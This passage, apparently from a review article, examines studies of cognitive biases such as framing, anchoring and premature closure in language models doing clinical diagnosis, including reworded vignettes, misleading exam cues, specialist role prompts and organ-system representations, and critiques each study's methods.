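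Sibbald and colleagues think the two experiments disagree about late suggestions because their participants were revising a list, whereas Kostopoulou's doctors had committed to a single diagnosis. A doctor can add a disease to a list without abandoning an earlier diagnosis. Sibbald and colleagues' participants also received the full case whatever they had first suspected, so early suggestions could not lead them to ask better questions. Isabel also had more information about the case in the late group. Early suggestions may therefore be better in a real consultation, where the doctor has to find the information. Neither experiment settles this for software or for language models.

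### How large the benefits are

| Remedy | Gain, in percentage points | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar on biases (Sherbino and colleagues) | None detected | Other students, not randomized |
| Exercise on look-alike diseases (Mamede and colleagues) | 16 after a misleading case | Randomized |
| Software after an unaided attempt (Friedman and colleagues) | 6 | Same people's first attempt |
| List before any questions (Kostopoulou and colleagues) | 6 | Randomized |
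| List after a first diagnosis (Kostopoulou and colleagues) | 2, possibly chance | Randomized |
| Software after the full case (Sibbald and colleagues) | 9 | Same people's previous list |

The exercise on look-alike diseases and the early list have the best support, because both beat a randomized comparison group. The 16 points can't be compared with the 6, because they apply only to cases that researchers designed to mislead people. Reflection and checklists probably help a little, and teaching doctors to recognize biases has the weakest record.

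All the figures in the table come from written or simulated cases, most of them difficult. Doctors are right more often in ordinary practice, so the gains there would probably be smaller. None of these experiments measured harm to patients. A language model that raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points on hard vignettes has only matched software from the 1990s. To show that the model itself helped, a trial needs a comparison group of doctors who take a second look at the cases without it.

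## Language models tested on reworded cases

To test a language model for framing effects, researchers can write two versions of a case with the same clinical facts, changing only the wording or the order, and give each to the model many times in separate conversations. The effect of the change is a simple subtraction:

Framing gap = share of answers recommending X after version A − share recommending X after version B

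If two versions of a case state the same facts, any difference in the model's answers larger than chance would produce is an inconsistency, whichever answer is right. The method isolates the effect of wording well but doesn't test the model in real care, because the model reads a finished paragraph and nobody acts on its answer. Many experiments also change more than the wording, by adding a misleading sentence or altering a finding, which makes their results harder to interpret.

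### The same facts in different words

In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. They wrote a pair of vignettes for each of ten biases and told the models to answer as 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 showed a clear bias in nine of the ten pairs, according to a news account of the experiment, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025).

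One pair of vignettes resembled the lung cancer choice that McNeil and colleagues gave physicians in 1982. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the vignette gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality figures. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier research on physicians.

Another pair changed only the order of the facts. When the vignette opened with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 included pulmonary embolism among the possible diagnoses every time. When it opened with the patient's history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, GPT-4 did so only 26% of the time. The order should make no difference under Bayes' rule. This result is more worrying than the surgery one, because a doctor relying on the other 74% of lists would get no reminder of embolism. Doctors make a similar mistake when they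 assume that a chronic disease explains a new symptom.

GPT-4 also judged the same treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. It did much better at using base rates (how common a disease is), which people often neglect when they interpret a screening test. It calculated the probability of disease correctly 94% of the time for a common disease and 93% for a rare one.

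Gemini 1.0 Pro had a different pattern of errors. It showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case. In a case about giving in to pressure, it was less likely to order a test that someone had requested. Therefore, a bias found in one model may not exist in another.

The 500 clinicians were one model answering 500 slightly different prompts, so the experiment was smaller than it looks. The clinicians' invented characteristics made no significant difference to the bias. Each bias had only one pair of vignettes. Repetition gives a precise estimate of the gap for that pair, but another pair might have produced a much smaller gap. The lung cancer problem is also famous, so GPT-4's training data probably included published accounts of how people answer it.

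### Misleading sentences added to exam questions

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, used many more cases but a looser design. To build their test, BiasMedQA, they took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence favouring a wrong answer. They used seven such sentences, each representing a different bias. For "frequency bias", the sentence said that the wrong answer was the diagnosis doctors most often made in such cases. For "false consensus", it said that the model believed most of its colleagues favoured that answer.

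Every model became less accurate when the researchers added the sentences. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and lost an average of 5.1 points. Mixtral-8x7B lost 7.7 points, GPT-3.5 lost 17.8 and Llama 2 70B lost 20.1. False consensus reduced accuracy the most, by 14 points for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer reduced its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

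As Norman argued about the experiments on students, it could be reasonable to shift somewhat towards a misleading cue. But an exam question normally contains enough information to settle the answer, so a vague remark about colleagues should rarely change it. Other sentences are odd, such as the claim that the hospital has been using the wrong answer for ten years, which means little if that answer is a disease.

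Schmidgall and colleagues also tested safeguards. A short warning about the bias raised accuracy on the altered questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points for every model except PMC Llama 13B, a small medical model. Giving GPT-4 two worked examples, one where the cue led to a wrong answer and one where it did not, raised its average to 75.2%. The researchers conclude that the safeguards did not fully restore accuracy, but 75.2% is higher than GPT-4's score on the original questions. The examples may have helped GPT-4 with exam questions in general as well as with the bias. Giving it the same examples before unaltered questions would separate the two effects. Llama 2 70B did worse with the examples than without them.

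A similar experiment in 2026 covered radiology. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board exam, half of them with images. Each question had four possible answers, and each appeared once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three misleading ones. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, gives these averages without naming the models:

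| Average accuracy | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Striking but misleading fact added | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Confident, expert-sounding statement added | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On questions with images, all three misleading prompts pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models must have been following the prompts to particular wrong answers, including on many questions they had previously answered correctly. Dietrich and colleagues think misleading language may override what is in the image. The models' weaker ability to interpret images probably contributed by making them rely more on the text. Human radiologists also report different features on the same film when they read a different history, but the effect on these models was very large, a loss of 40 to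 45 points from a starting accuracy of about 60%.

The misleading fact is the closest of the three to a salient distracting feature. It lowered the models' scores by only 4 points on text questions, whereas a single misleading detail lowered attending doctors' scores by 60 points in *Misleading one detail*. These results can't be used to compare skill, because the doctors had no answer options and the researchers chose the details to mislead them. But they suggest that models have more trouble with a confident assertion than with a stray clinical fact, at least in text.

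Dietrich's team tested two safeguards. The first was an instruction in the prompt to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering. The second was an example, shown to the model first, of a misleading prompt that led to a wrong answer. The instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. The example raised it by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. If these are averages over the three misleading prompts, the instruction recovered about half of the loss on text questions, and the example recovered a little over half on image questions. Accuracy on image questions would still be only about 41% with the example.

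### Cases that look familiar

A model can also go wrong because the case itself resembles a familiar one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual solution stops someone from seeing that the problem needs a different one.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke the effect. In one, a patient born without a brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that medical texts often mention alongside bleeding in the brain. A brain bleed is impossible in this patient. About half of the questions offered the option of seeking more information, which was sometimes the right answer when a reflex diagnosis or treatment looked tempting.

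The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The best scored about 50%: DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and OpenAI's o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. In answer to a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 recommended a special forehead cuff, but no such cuff exists.

Kim and colleagues kept only questions that they thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer, but a majority of the five physicians answered incorrectly on 20 of the 100, which casts some doubt on the test. The researchers argue that those 20 questions were hard rather than faulty, since the models tended to get each one consistently right or consistently wrong. But a wrong answer key could produce the same consistency. The test also has no ordinary versions of the questions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the misleading pattern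 and how much from the strangeness of the cases.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, added the missing comparison. They created 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair points to one disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the findings that distinguish that disease from a close competitor, so the correct diagnosis changes. In this test a model that gives the same answer to both versions is making the mistake. Chen and colleagues measured it like this:

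Bias trap rate = pairs where the model keeps the old diagnosis ÷ pairs where it diagnosed the first case correctly

This leaves out models that moved to some third, equally wrong disease. Their published figures allow a fuller breakdown:

| Model | First case correct | Of those: kept old diagnosis | Gave the right new one | Gave another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
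| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models develop stronger expectations and so more often keep the old diagnosis after the case has changed. The breakdown of answers supports this only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but it more often named some other wrong diagnosis, so it was no better at finding the new one.

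The cases are also unusual because Chen and colleagues selected patients for whom the two leading diseases were almost equally probable. This helps explain why even the best models got only about half of the first cases right. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them, but no physicians tried to diagnose the cases, so it isn't clear that doctors would do better.

Before including a pair of cases, the researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the second case really pointed to the new disease, and at least two of them had to agree. The same models then usually failed to name that disease when they diagnosed the case themselves. They could apparently recognize the right answer when it was suggested but often didn't produce it, although they may have agreed partly because of the suggestion. This bears on the dispute about missing knowledge because it resembles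 the failure to access the right knowledge that Norman describes.

Chen and colleagues classified over 35% of GPT-5's errors as cases where the written reasoning left out the decisive finding. To counter this, they built a system around a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, that lists the findings for and against each disease and penalizes diseases whose expected findings are missing. This is close to the deliberate reflection that Mamede's group taught to residents. The system raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 12% to 20%, and training on similar cases raised it to 24%. That doubled the original share, but the system still got at least one answer wrong in about three-quarters of the pairs.

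### A cough that began before the drug

A much smaller test from 2026 shows the same kind of mistake in one ordinary case. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, wrote a prompt about a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who started coughing two months ago. She goes to a routine check-up, forgets to mention the cough, learns that she has high blood pressure and leaves with a prescription for enalapril. Farag instructs the model to act as a lung specialist, work out what triggered the cough and ask questions until it is confident.

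*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes a case that Farag gave to eight models in September 2025. The patient's cough began before they took enalapril, so the drug can't have triggered it. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs well known for causing a dry cough, and all eight models attributed the cough to it without asking a question. Some advised stopping the drug, which would leave the patient's blood pressure untreated. Some didn't correct the error even after Farag asked for a timeline of events.

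Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, and Grok 4.20 was right some of the time. The other 11 always failed, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Several of those 11 ran in modes that reason at length before answering.

Grok runs several copies of itself that debate a question. Farag thinks it succeeded when one copy happened to check the order of events, which was more likely in longer debates. Polevikov reports that Grok succeeded 2.5% of the time in debates under 33 seconds and 97.5% of the time in longer ones, over 40 runs in total. These can't be success rates for two separate groups, because each percentage would require at least 40 runs. They may be shares of all the runs, which would make them weaker evidence of how much the extra time helped.

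This is one informal prompt, and its expected answer, silent reflux (stomach contents irritating the throat without heartburn), is hard to infer from the details given. Asthma can also cause a cough. Models that blamed enalapril reasoned badly, but those that only failed to name reflux may not have. A matched prompt without enalapril would show how much of the failure was due to mentioning the drug. Even so, it is striking that so many models from different companies made the same mistake about the order of two events, and that most still made it six months later.

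The tendency also appears outside medicine. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, responded to how a problem looked instead of what it required. The researchers ran them all without extended reasoning.

### Reasoning errors on real oncology notes

Tests on invented cases cannot establish whether models make these errors on doctors' real, untidy notes. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, gave GPT-4 real notes and read its written reasoning. They asked it to extract facts, interpret them and, for the prostate cancer patients, recommend what to do next. The 64 notes produced 1,422 responses. The researchers did not reword the notes, so they could not measure the effect of a cue.

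GPT-4 made errors in 27.4% of its responses to notes on breast and pancreatic cancer and in about 20% of its responses to notes on prostate cancer. Most were reasoning errors rather than misread questions or invented information. Kenaston and colleagues report that confirmation bias and anchoring were the most common types. In the prostate cancer responses, premature closure and anchoring were most common when GPT-4 recommended care.

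Two reviewers in Kenaston and colleagues' study agreed closely on the type of error, with kappa values of 0.85 to 0.89. In Zwaan and colleagues' experiment, physicians looking for biases in other doctors' work barely agreed more often than chance. Models may be easier to judge because they write out each step, but the main reason for the higher agreement is probably that Kenaston and colleagues gave reviewers a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, with narrower definitions than usual. A response counts as confirmation bias if the model skipped a step needed to check that information was appropriate, and as premature closure if the model reached an appropriate answer without enough evidence. Reviewers can agree that a step is missing without knowing whether anything like a bias caused the omission.

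Other clinicians rated 487 of the recommendations for prostate cancer without knowing how the reviewers had classified them. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored lower and departed from treatment guidelines more often. The potentially harmful ones disproportionately involved confirmation bias, anchoring or ignoring relevant information. This is useful evidence that the errors matter, but some of the association arises because a plainly wrong recommendation is likely to get both an error label and a low score.

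Kenaston and colleagues did not ask doctors to do the same tasks, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 was worse than a clinician reading the same notes. They also used later models to check GPT-4's reasoning. These were fairly good at recognizing sound responses but poor at classifying errors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human reviewers on only 44% of the errors. Adding a second model as a reviewer therefore looked like a weak safeguard, at least with the models of 2024.

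### Where the biases come from

Models could acquire biases in pretraining, from text by people who have them, or in fine-tuning, from examples of how to answer. To separate the two, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its usual set of examples and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings. If biases come from fine-tuning, models trained on the same examples should have similar biases. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same pretrained base should have similar biases even when fine-tuned on different examples.

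The researchers measured 32 general biases, such as framing and anchoring, by comparing answers to neutral and biased prompts. Each model then had a list of 32 scores. To see which grouping fitted better, they used several measures, including the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is a model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

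Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning examples and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning examples, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped considerably.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction. After the swap, most versions of each model were still biased in their original direction. Fine-tuning seems to have brought the bias out, while pretraining largely determined its direction. "Planted in pretraining" is a fair summary, though the pretrained models themselves showed very little bias.

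T5 and OLMo also differ in size and internal design, so the pretraining text may not be the only cause of the difference. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike, so this is a less serious concern. All four are small, general-purpose models, and none of the biases tested concerned diagnosis.

If the result holds for medical models, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on carefully chosen cases might change how strongly a bias appears without removing it. The cough test is consistent with this, since the link between ACE inhibitors and coughing is common in medical writing and usually correct. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) similarly argues that models' errors resemble human biases but come from correlations in the training data and a limited ability to reason about causes.

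Dietrich instead thinks confident statements misled the radiology models because training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing. Itzhak and colleagues' experiment doesn't count against this, because they fine-tuned on example answers and did not test training on human preferences. Both explanations could be right. Pretraining may make models rely on familiar patterns, and preference training may make them defer to whoever sounds sure.

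### Whether newer reasoning models do better

Newer models are less easily misled by planted sentences. *HALF* (2025) reports a rerun of BiasMedQA in which o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered 92.5% of the neutral questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 points when the misleading sentences were added. The frequency sentence lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, and by 25 points for DeepSeek V3. In the radiology experiment, the five reasoning models were more accurate overall than the other five, whose accuracy on image questions was disproportionately reduced by misleading prompts.

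Some of this may be due to the models' size or their familiarity with the questions. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which covers eight general biases in 45 models, reports that larger models and more specific prompts reduced bias. The licensing exam questions have been public for years. If a model has effectively memorized an answer, a misleading remark is unlikely to change it, but the model may be no better at handling such a remark about a real patient.

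Reasoning models do much worse when the familiar pattern points to the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before answering, usually failed the changed cases in MedEinst. In BiasMedQA, the case still looks like the correct disease, so a model can do well by recognizing the pattern and ignoring the extra sentence. In MedEinst and the cough test, recognizing the pattern leads to the error, and the model has to notice one finding or date that doesn't fit. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early most needs an assistant to notice that kind of detail.

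The fairest way to measure what reasoning adds is to compare the same model with and without it. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this by asking 193 questions from a British physicians' exam, each three times. The quick mode was right 94.8% of the time and the reasoning mode 97.2%. So few errors left little room for improvement, and none of the questions had a reworded version. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* compares some older models with versions trained to reason, and reports that reasoning can even do harm when a model's answers to altered questions are already inconsistent.

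A framing gap can also shrink for a bad reason. If a model recommends surgery every time, its gap is zero, even if half of the patients would be better off without an operation. In *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, researchers checked for this by giving reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek ten medical scenarios in differently biased versions. They measured how varied the answers were with Shannon entropy:

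H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the share of responses giving each one. H is 1 if a model splits evenly between two treatments and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

One of the models reduced six of the ten biases, but its answers were inflexible. Hindsight bias persisted across the models, and so did the post hoc fallacy, the assumption that whatever came first was the cause. The models' answers also differed significantly from those of 2,507 practising physicians in all ten scenarios. Disagreeing with physicians isn't always a mistake, but reasonable doctors might disagree with each other in these scenarios, and a model that always gives the same recommendation doesn't show the user this disagreement.

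## Specialty data, specialist roles and organ systems in language models

In the tests on reworded cases, the misleading cue was in the case or the question. A language model might also favour one organ system before it receives a case, either because developers trained it on one department's records or because a prompt assigns it a specialist role. There is limited evidence that AI inherits organ-specific framing from its training data, though the idea seems plausible because medicine divides much of its data by specialty.

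### What the models learn from

General-purpose models don't fit the premise that a model learns from one specialty's data well, because developers train them on text from every field. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which examines where open models pick up clinical information, points out that these models do not train on electronic patient records. Neurologists presumably write most of the neurology articles in the training data, so the models could still pick up neurologists' habits, but they also learn from articles by cardiologists and other specialists.

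Many single-purpose tools fit the premise better. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes specialist models trained for tasks such as interpreting medical images or physiological signals. A program trained only on ECGs can report only what an ECG shows, usually from a fixed list of findings, so every other disease in effect has a probability of zero. A doctor who knows about this design limit can allow for it. Language models are a harder case because they can name any disease but might stop naming some after further training on one field.

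### Training on one specialty's questions

In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this. They built S-MedQA, a dataset of about 24,000 medical exam questions sorted into 15 specialties. GPT-3.5 assigned the labels, and a medical expert checked samples of them. The researchers then fine-tuned eight small open models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo, separately on each of six specialties, and tested every version on all six.

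These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Accuracy on questions about | Before fine-tuning | Trained on same specialty | Trained on best other specialty | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 64.0% | 69.3% | 69.9% (neurology) | 72.9% |
| Gastroenterology | 67.5% | 73.3% | 76.5% (cardiology) | 79.5% |
| Infectious diseases | 65.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% (cardiology) | 75.4% |
| Neurology | 66.8% | 76.9% | 76.2% (cardiology) | 77.8% |
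| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 65.0% | 68.7% | 70.5% (cardiology) | 70.8% |
| Paediatrics | 64.5% | 70.2% | 71.7% (neurology) | 74.1% |

When training used a single specialty, the matching one gave the best result only for neurology. The paper says the matching specialty was never best, but its figures show this exception. Training on all six specialties together worked best in every case, though it also used far more questions.

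The gaps between specialties are small. The cardiology test had only 80 questions, so neurology's lead of 0.6 points there is about half a question. The result shows only that the choice of specialty hardly mattered, not that neurology is good preparation for cardiology.

Training on the matching field may have a small benefit. Across all eight models, the matching specialty came first or tied for first in 15 of 48 comparisons, according to the published figures. With six specialties to choose from, chance would give about 8. However, nine of the 15 come from just two of the models.

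Yan and colleagues also measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the clinical terms in the test questions. Training on any one specialty raised the probability of the terms from all six, even though the specialties differ in vocabulary, while training on social science questions lowered it. On average, 63% of the clinical terms overlapped between training and test questions from the same specialty, compared with 33% between different specialties. They conclude that the fine-tuning mostly moved the model towards medicine in general and added little knowledge of a particular field.

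This counts against a simple form of inheritance. If training on cardiology questions gave a model a cardiologist's narrow view, it should have made heart terms more probable and other terms less probable, and lowered accuracy in other fields. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8 points on infectious diseases after training on cardiology alone. The two Llama 2 models got worse after most of the fine-tuning, but this also happened when they were tested on the specialty they were trained on, so narrowing probably doesn't explain the decline.

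Multiple-choice accuracy still can't show whether a differential has narrowed. One question in the dataset describes a tall young man with flexible joints and a sudden, ripping chest pain that spreads to his back. The model must pick which of four heart murmurs he is most likely to have, so the question writer had already chosen the organ. Even when the options are diseases from different fields, the correct one is listed, and a model can select it without being able to produce it unprompted, as seemed to happen in the MedEinst test.

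Exam questions are also a poor substitute for a clinic's records. They cover a field's diseases fairly evenly, whereas a heart clinic's records repeat a few diagnoses thousands of times and omit the ones its doctors missed. A few thousand exam questions may not teach a model this skew, which would narrow the range of diagnoses it considers.

### Specialist roles in one ambiguous case

A role prompt is much easier to test than a training set. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o (August 2024 version) play a paediatric neurologist, a paediatric rheumatologist, a child psychiatrist and a general paediatrician. The fictional patient was a girl who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms, separation anxiety and changed handwriting after an infection. Some doctors would diagnose PANDAS, in which a streptococcal infection is supposed to trigger an immune reaction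 with psychiatric symptoms. Others doubt that the infection causes the symptoms, and the specialties have argued about it for decades.

GPT-4o interpreted the same record differently in each of the four roles. In the neurologist role, its objection was that infections are too common in children to prove anything. In the rheumatologist role, it rated the infectious explanation as plausible, by analogy with other immune illnesses that follow infections. In the psychiatrist role, its interpretation was obsessive-compulsive disorder with an unusually abrupt start, and in the paediatrician role it tended to defer to the specialists. When the researchers prompted it in the psychiatrist role to explain why nobody had ordered a strep test, its answer was that paediatricians do those tests.

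Moore and colleagues then put the girl through 16 consultations, with the specialists in six orders, and ran each order three times. After each consultation they scored belief in an infectious trigger from 0 to 10. The paediatrician's belief rose as consultations accumulated. A first round with the rheumatologist raised it significantly, but a first round with the neurologist or the psychiatrist did not. The rheumatologist's belief was higher when the girl had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than when she had seen them in the reverse order.

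This looks like diagnostic momentum, because each role wrote notes that became part of the next role's prompt. Moore and colleagues report that hiding early notes weakened their influence. But the sequence of roles could also change the evidence, because the simulator released most test results only after someone had requested the test. A paediatrician who came after a rheumatologist may have had more results, so some of the change in belief could have been reasonable.

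The experiment used one model and one invented child, with 18 runs in total. Its very small p-values reflect how consistent the results were for this case and are not evidence that other cases would give the same results. Doctors also disagree about the right answer, so none of the roles was clearly wrong.

The prompts had also supplied some of the scepticism. The published example, for the paediatrician, instructs the model to be cautious about overdiagnosis and to avoid "jumping to rare explanations", and it lists research that casts doubt on PANDAS. A model that follows these instructions hasn't necessarily learned a paediatrician's prejudices from its training data.

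When the researchers asked the model, in its paediatrician role, for a list of likely diagnoses instead of an opinion on the infection, it named PANS by the second consultation. PANS is a broader diagnosis than PANDAS and allows for other triggers. When asked only for an opinion, the model in the same role was still sceptical at the tenth consultation. The two answers are compatible, since a doctor can diagnose PANS without blaming an infection. But the model could evidently still list the diagnosis in that role, and asking for a list first may be a simple way to recover it.

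### Finding organ systems inside a model

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of 11 open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They tested whether the models represent organ systems separately, and whether a specialist role changes which of these representations a model relies on.

They started with 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. A professional coder had classified each patient's main diagnosis under ICD-9, an older version of the international classification of diseases, which has 17 chapters. Many chapters correspond to an organ system, such as the circulatory or digestive system. The researchers ran each summary through a model and recorded the numbers the model computed at each stage of processing, averaged over the whole text. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed those numbers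 as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each chapter, the researchers then calculated:

Chapter direction = average features of summaries in the chapter − average features of all other summaries

They converted this difference back into the model's own numbers, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. The further a summary lies along that direction, the more it looks like, for example, a circulatory case. They used half of the summaries to find the directions and the other half to test them.

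On the test half, the best single feature for each chapter separated its summaries from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. AUC is the chance that a random summary from the chapter ranks above a random one from elsewhere, so guessing would give 0.5. The features responded to more than disease names. In the Qwen models, a full summary activated all ten of its chapter's best features, while a disease name alone activated only two or three, and a summary from a neighbouring chapter usually activated none or one.

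A model can hold information without using it, so the researchers also added a chapter's direction to the model's internal numbers while it chose among the 17 chapters. This raised the probability of the correct choice by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by at most 2 points in the Gemma models, where two of the gains could be due to chance. Random directions of the same size generally raised it less or lowered it. The Qwen models, at least, seem to use these representations to some extent. That alone isn't organ-specific framing, because any competent doctor also distinguishes heart disease from lung disease.

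The researchers then gave ten of the models specialist roles for the same sorting task. A role that matched the true chapter raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points compared with no role. A wrong specialist role barely changed accuracy, which stayed within 0.3 points of the no-role result in the Qwen models and within about 2 points in the Gemma models trained to follow instructions.

This is weaker evidence of resistance to framing than it appears. The summaries included the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, where in many cases a doctor had already written the answer, so a model told to be a neurologist could still read "heart attack" and choose the circulatory chapter. Part of the gain from the matching role came from a hint, because the researchers chose that role by looking up the correct chapter. The published list of options also pairs several chapter names with the wrong codes, such as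 circulatory disease with the codes for respiratory disease. If the models saw that list, the errors may have made their answers less accurate in every condition.

### When a wrong role does harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues got a different result when the model wrote its own answers. They gave Qwen3.5-27B realistic health conversations about bones, joints and muscles, and assigned it no role, the role of a matching specialist or the role of an unrelated specialist. A senior resident in orthopaedic surgery and a medical student compared the answers for 38 cases without knowing which role, if any, the model had been assigned.

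Leaving out ties, the raters preferred no role to the wrong role by 50 to 20. They also preferred no role to the matching role by 41 to 23, although the senior rater's own 19 to 13 preference could be due to chance. Their comments describe something very like organ-specific framing. For a patient with six months of low back pain spreading to the leg, the answer written in the wrong role overemphasized cancer and blood diseases. Another wrong-role answer brought haematology into a question about a knee replacement. In the matching role, the model instead invented details, including a full set of vital signs for a patient whose conversation contained none.

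Nobody counted the diagnoses in these answers, so we can't tell from the comments how often the wrong role narrowed or diverted a differential. The raters also judged the same 38 cases, so their 70 judgements are weaker evidence than judgements of 70 separate cases would be. Still, this is the most direct sign so far that a specialist role can lead a model towards the wrong organ system.

Roles can matter in closed tasks too. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models (MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1) to act as an emergency doctor or nurse. The models decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases were 1,466 suspected strokes or transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain) from an emergency department, and 201 routine cases.

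The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. They also made the models choose emergency care more often overall. That probably explains much of both results, since choosing emergency care more often will be right more often for patients with suspected strokes and wrong more often for patients with minor complaints. A cardiologist makes much the same error when applying a heart clinic's usual rate of disease to a patient sent there by mistake. Telling the models to be "bold" or "cautious" had no consistent effect on how risky their choices were.

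Abdullahi and colleagues studied triage rather than diagnosis and tested no organ-specialist roles, but their result suggests how the other two experiments fit together. A role seems to act roughly like a prior in Bayes' rule, so its effect depends on how strongly the rest of the case points to one diagnosis. Suppose a neurologist role triples the odds of a neurological disease compared with a heart disease. If a discharge summary favours the heart disease by 1,000 to 1, the role reduces those odds to about 333 to 1, and the probability of heart disease falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. If a vague early history favours it by only 2 to 1, the same role cuts its probability from 67% to 40%, and the model ranks the neurological disease first.

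On this account, a wrong role did little harm to the sorting of discharge summaries because the summaries were informative. It did more harm in the case of the girl with sudden psychiatric symptoms, where the evidence was disputed, and in triage, where the models had only a short list of symptoms and history. The form of the answer also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that in a 17-way choice a role can change only which option the model picks, while in a written answer it can also change what the model emphasizes and how much authority it claims, and lead it to make up details.

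The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments used different models, prompts and tasks. A simple test would be to give one model the same hospital cases twice, once as full summaries and once as notes from the first hour with the final diagnosis removed. If the explanation is right, assigning the model the wrong specialist role should reduce its accuracy much more on the early notes, which are also what a doctor would have before making a diagnosis.

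### Medical models against general ones

If specialist roles are unreliable, developers might do better to train specialised models. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues that medicine needs them because its errors are so costly, and offers a mathematical case:

Risk of a general model = T × (1 − its accuracy) × C

Risk of a specialised model = (1 − its accuracy) × C

T is the number of tasks the general model handles and C is how serious an error is. The ratio of the general model's risk to the specialised model's doesn't depend on C, because C appears in both risks and cancels out. Wasi is therefore wrong to claim that the ratio grows without limit as errors become more serious. T makes the general model look worse only because that model is doing T jobs and the specialised model is doing one. A hospital that replaced it with T specialised models would have to add up their risks too. The remaining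 question is which model is more accurate at each job, and only experiments can answer it.

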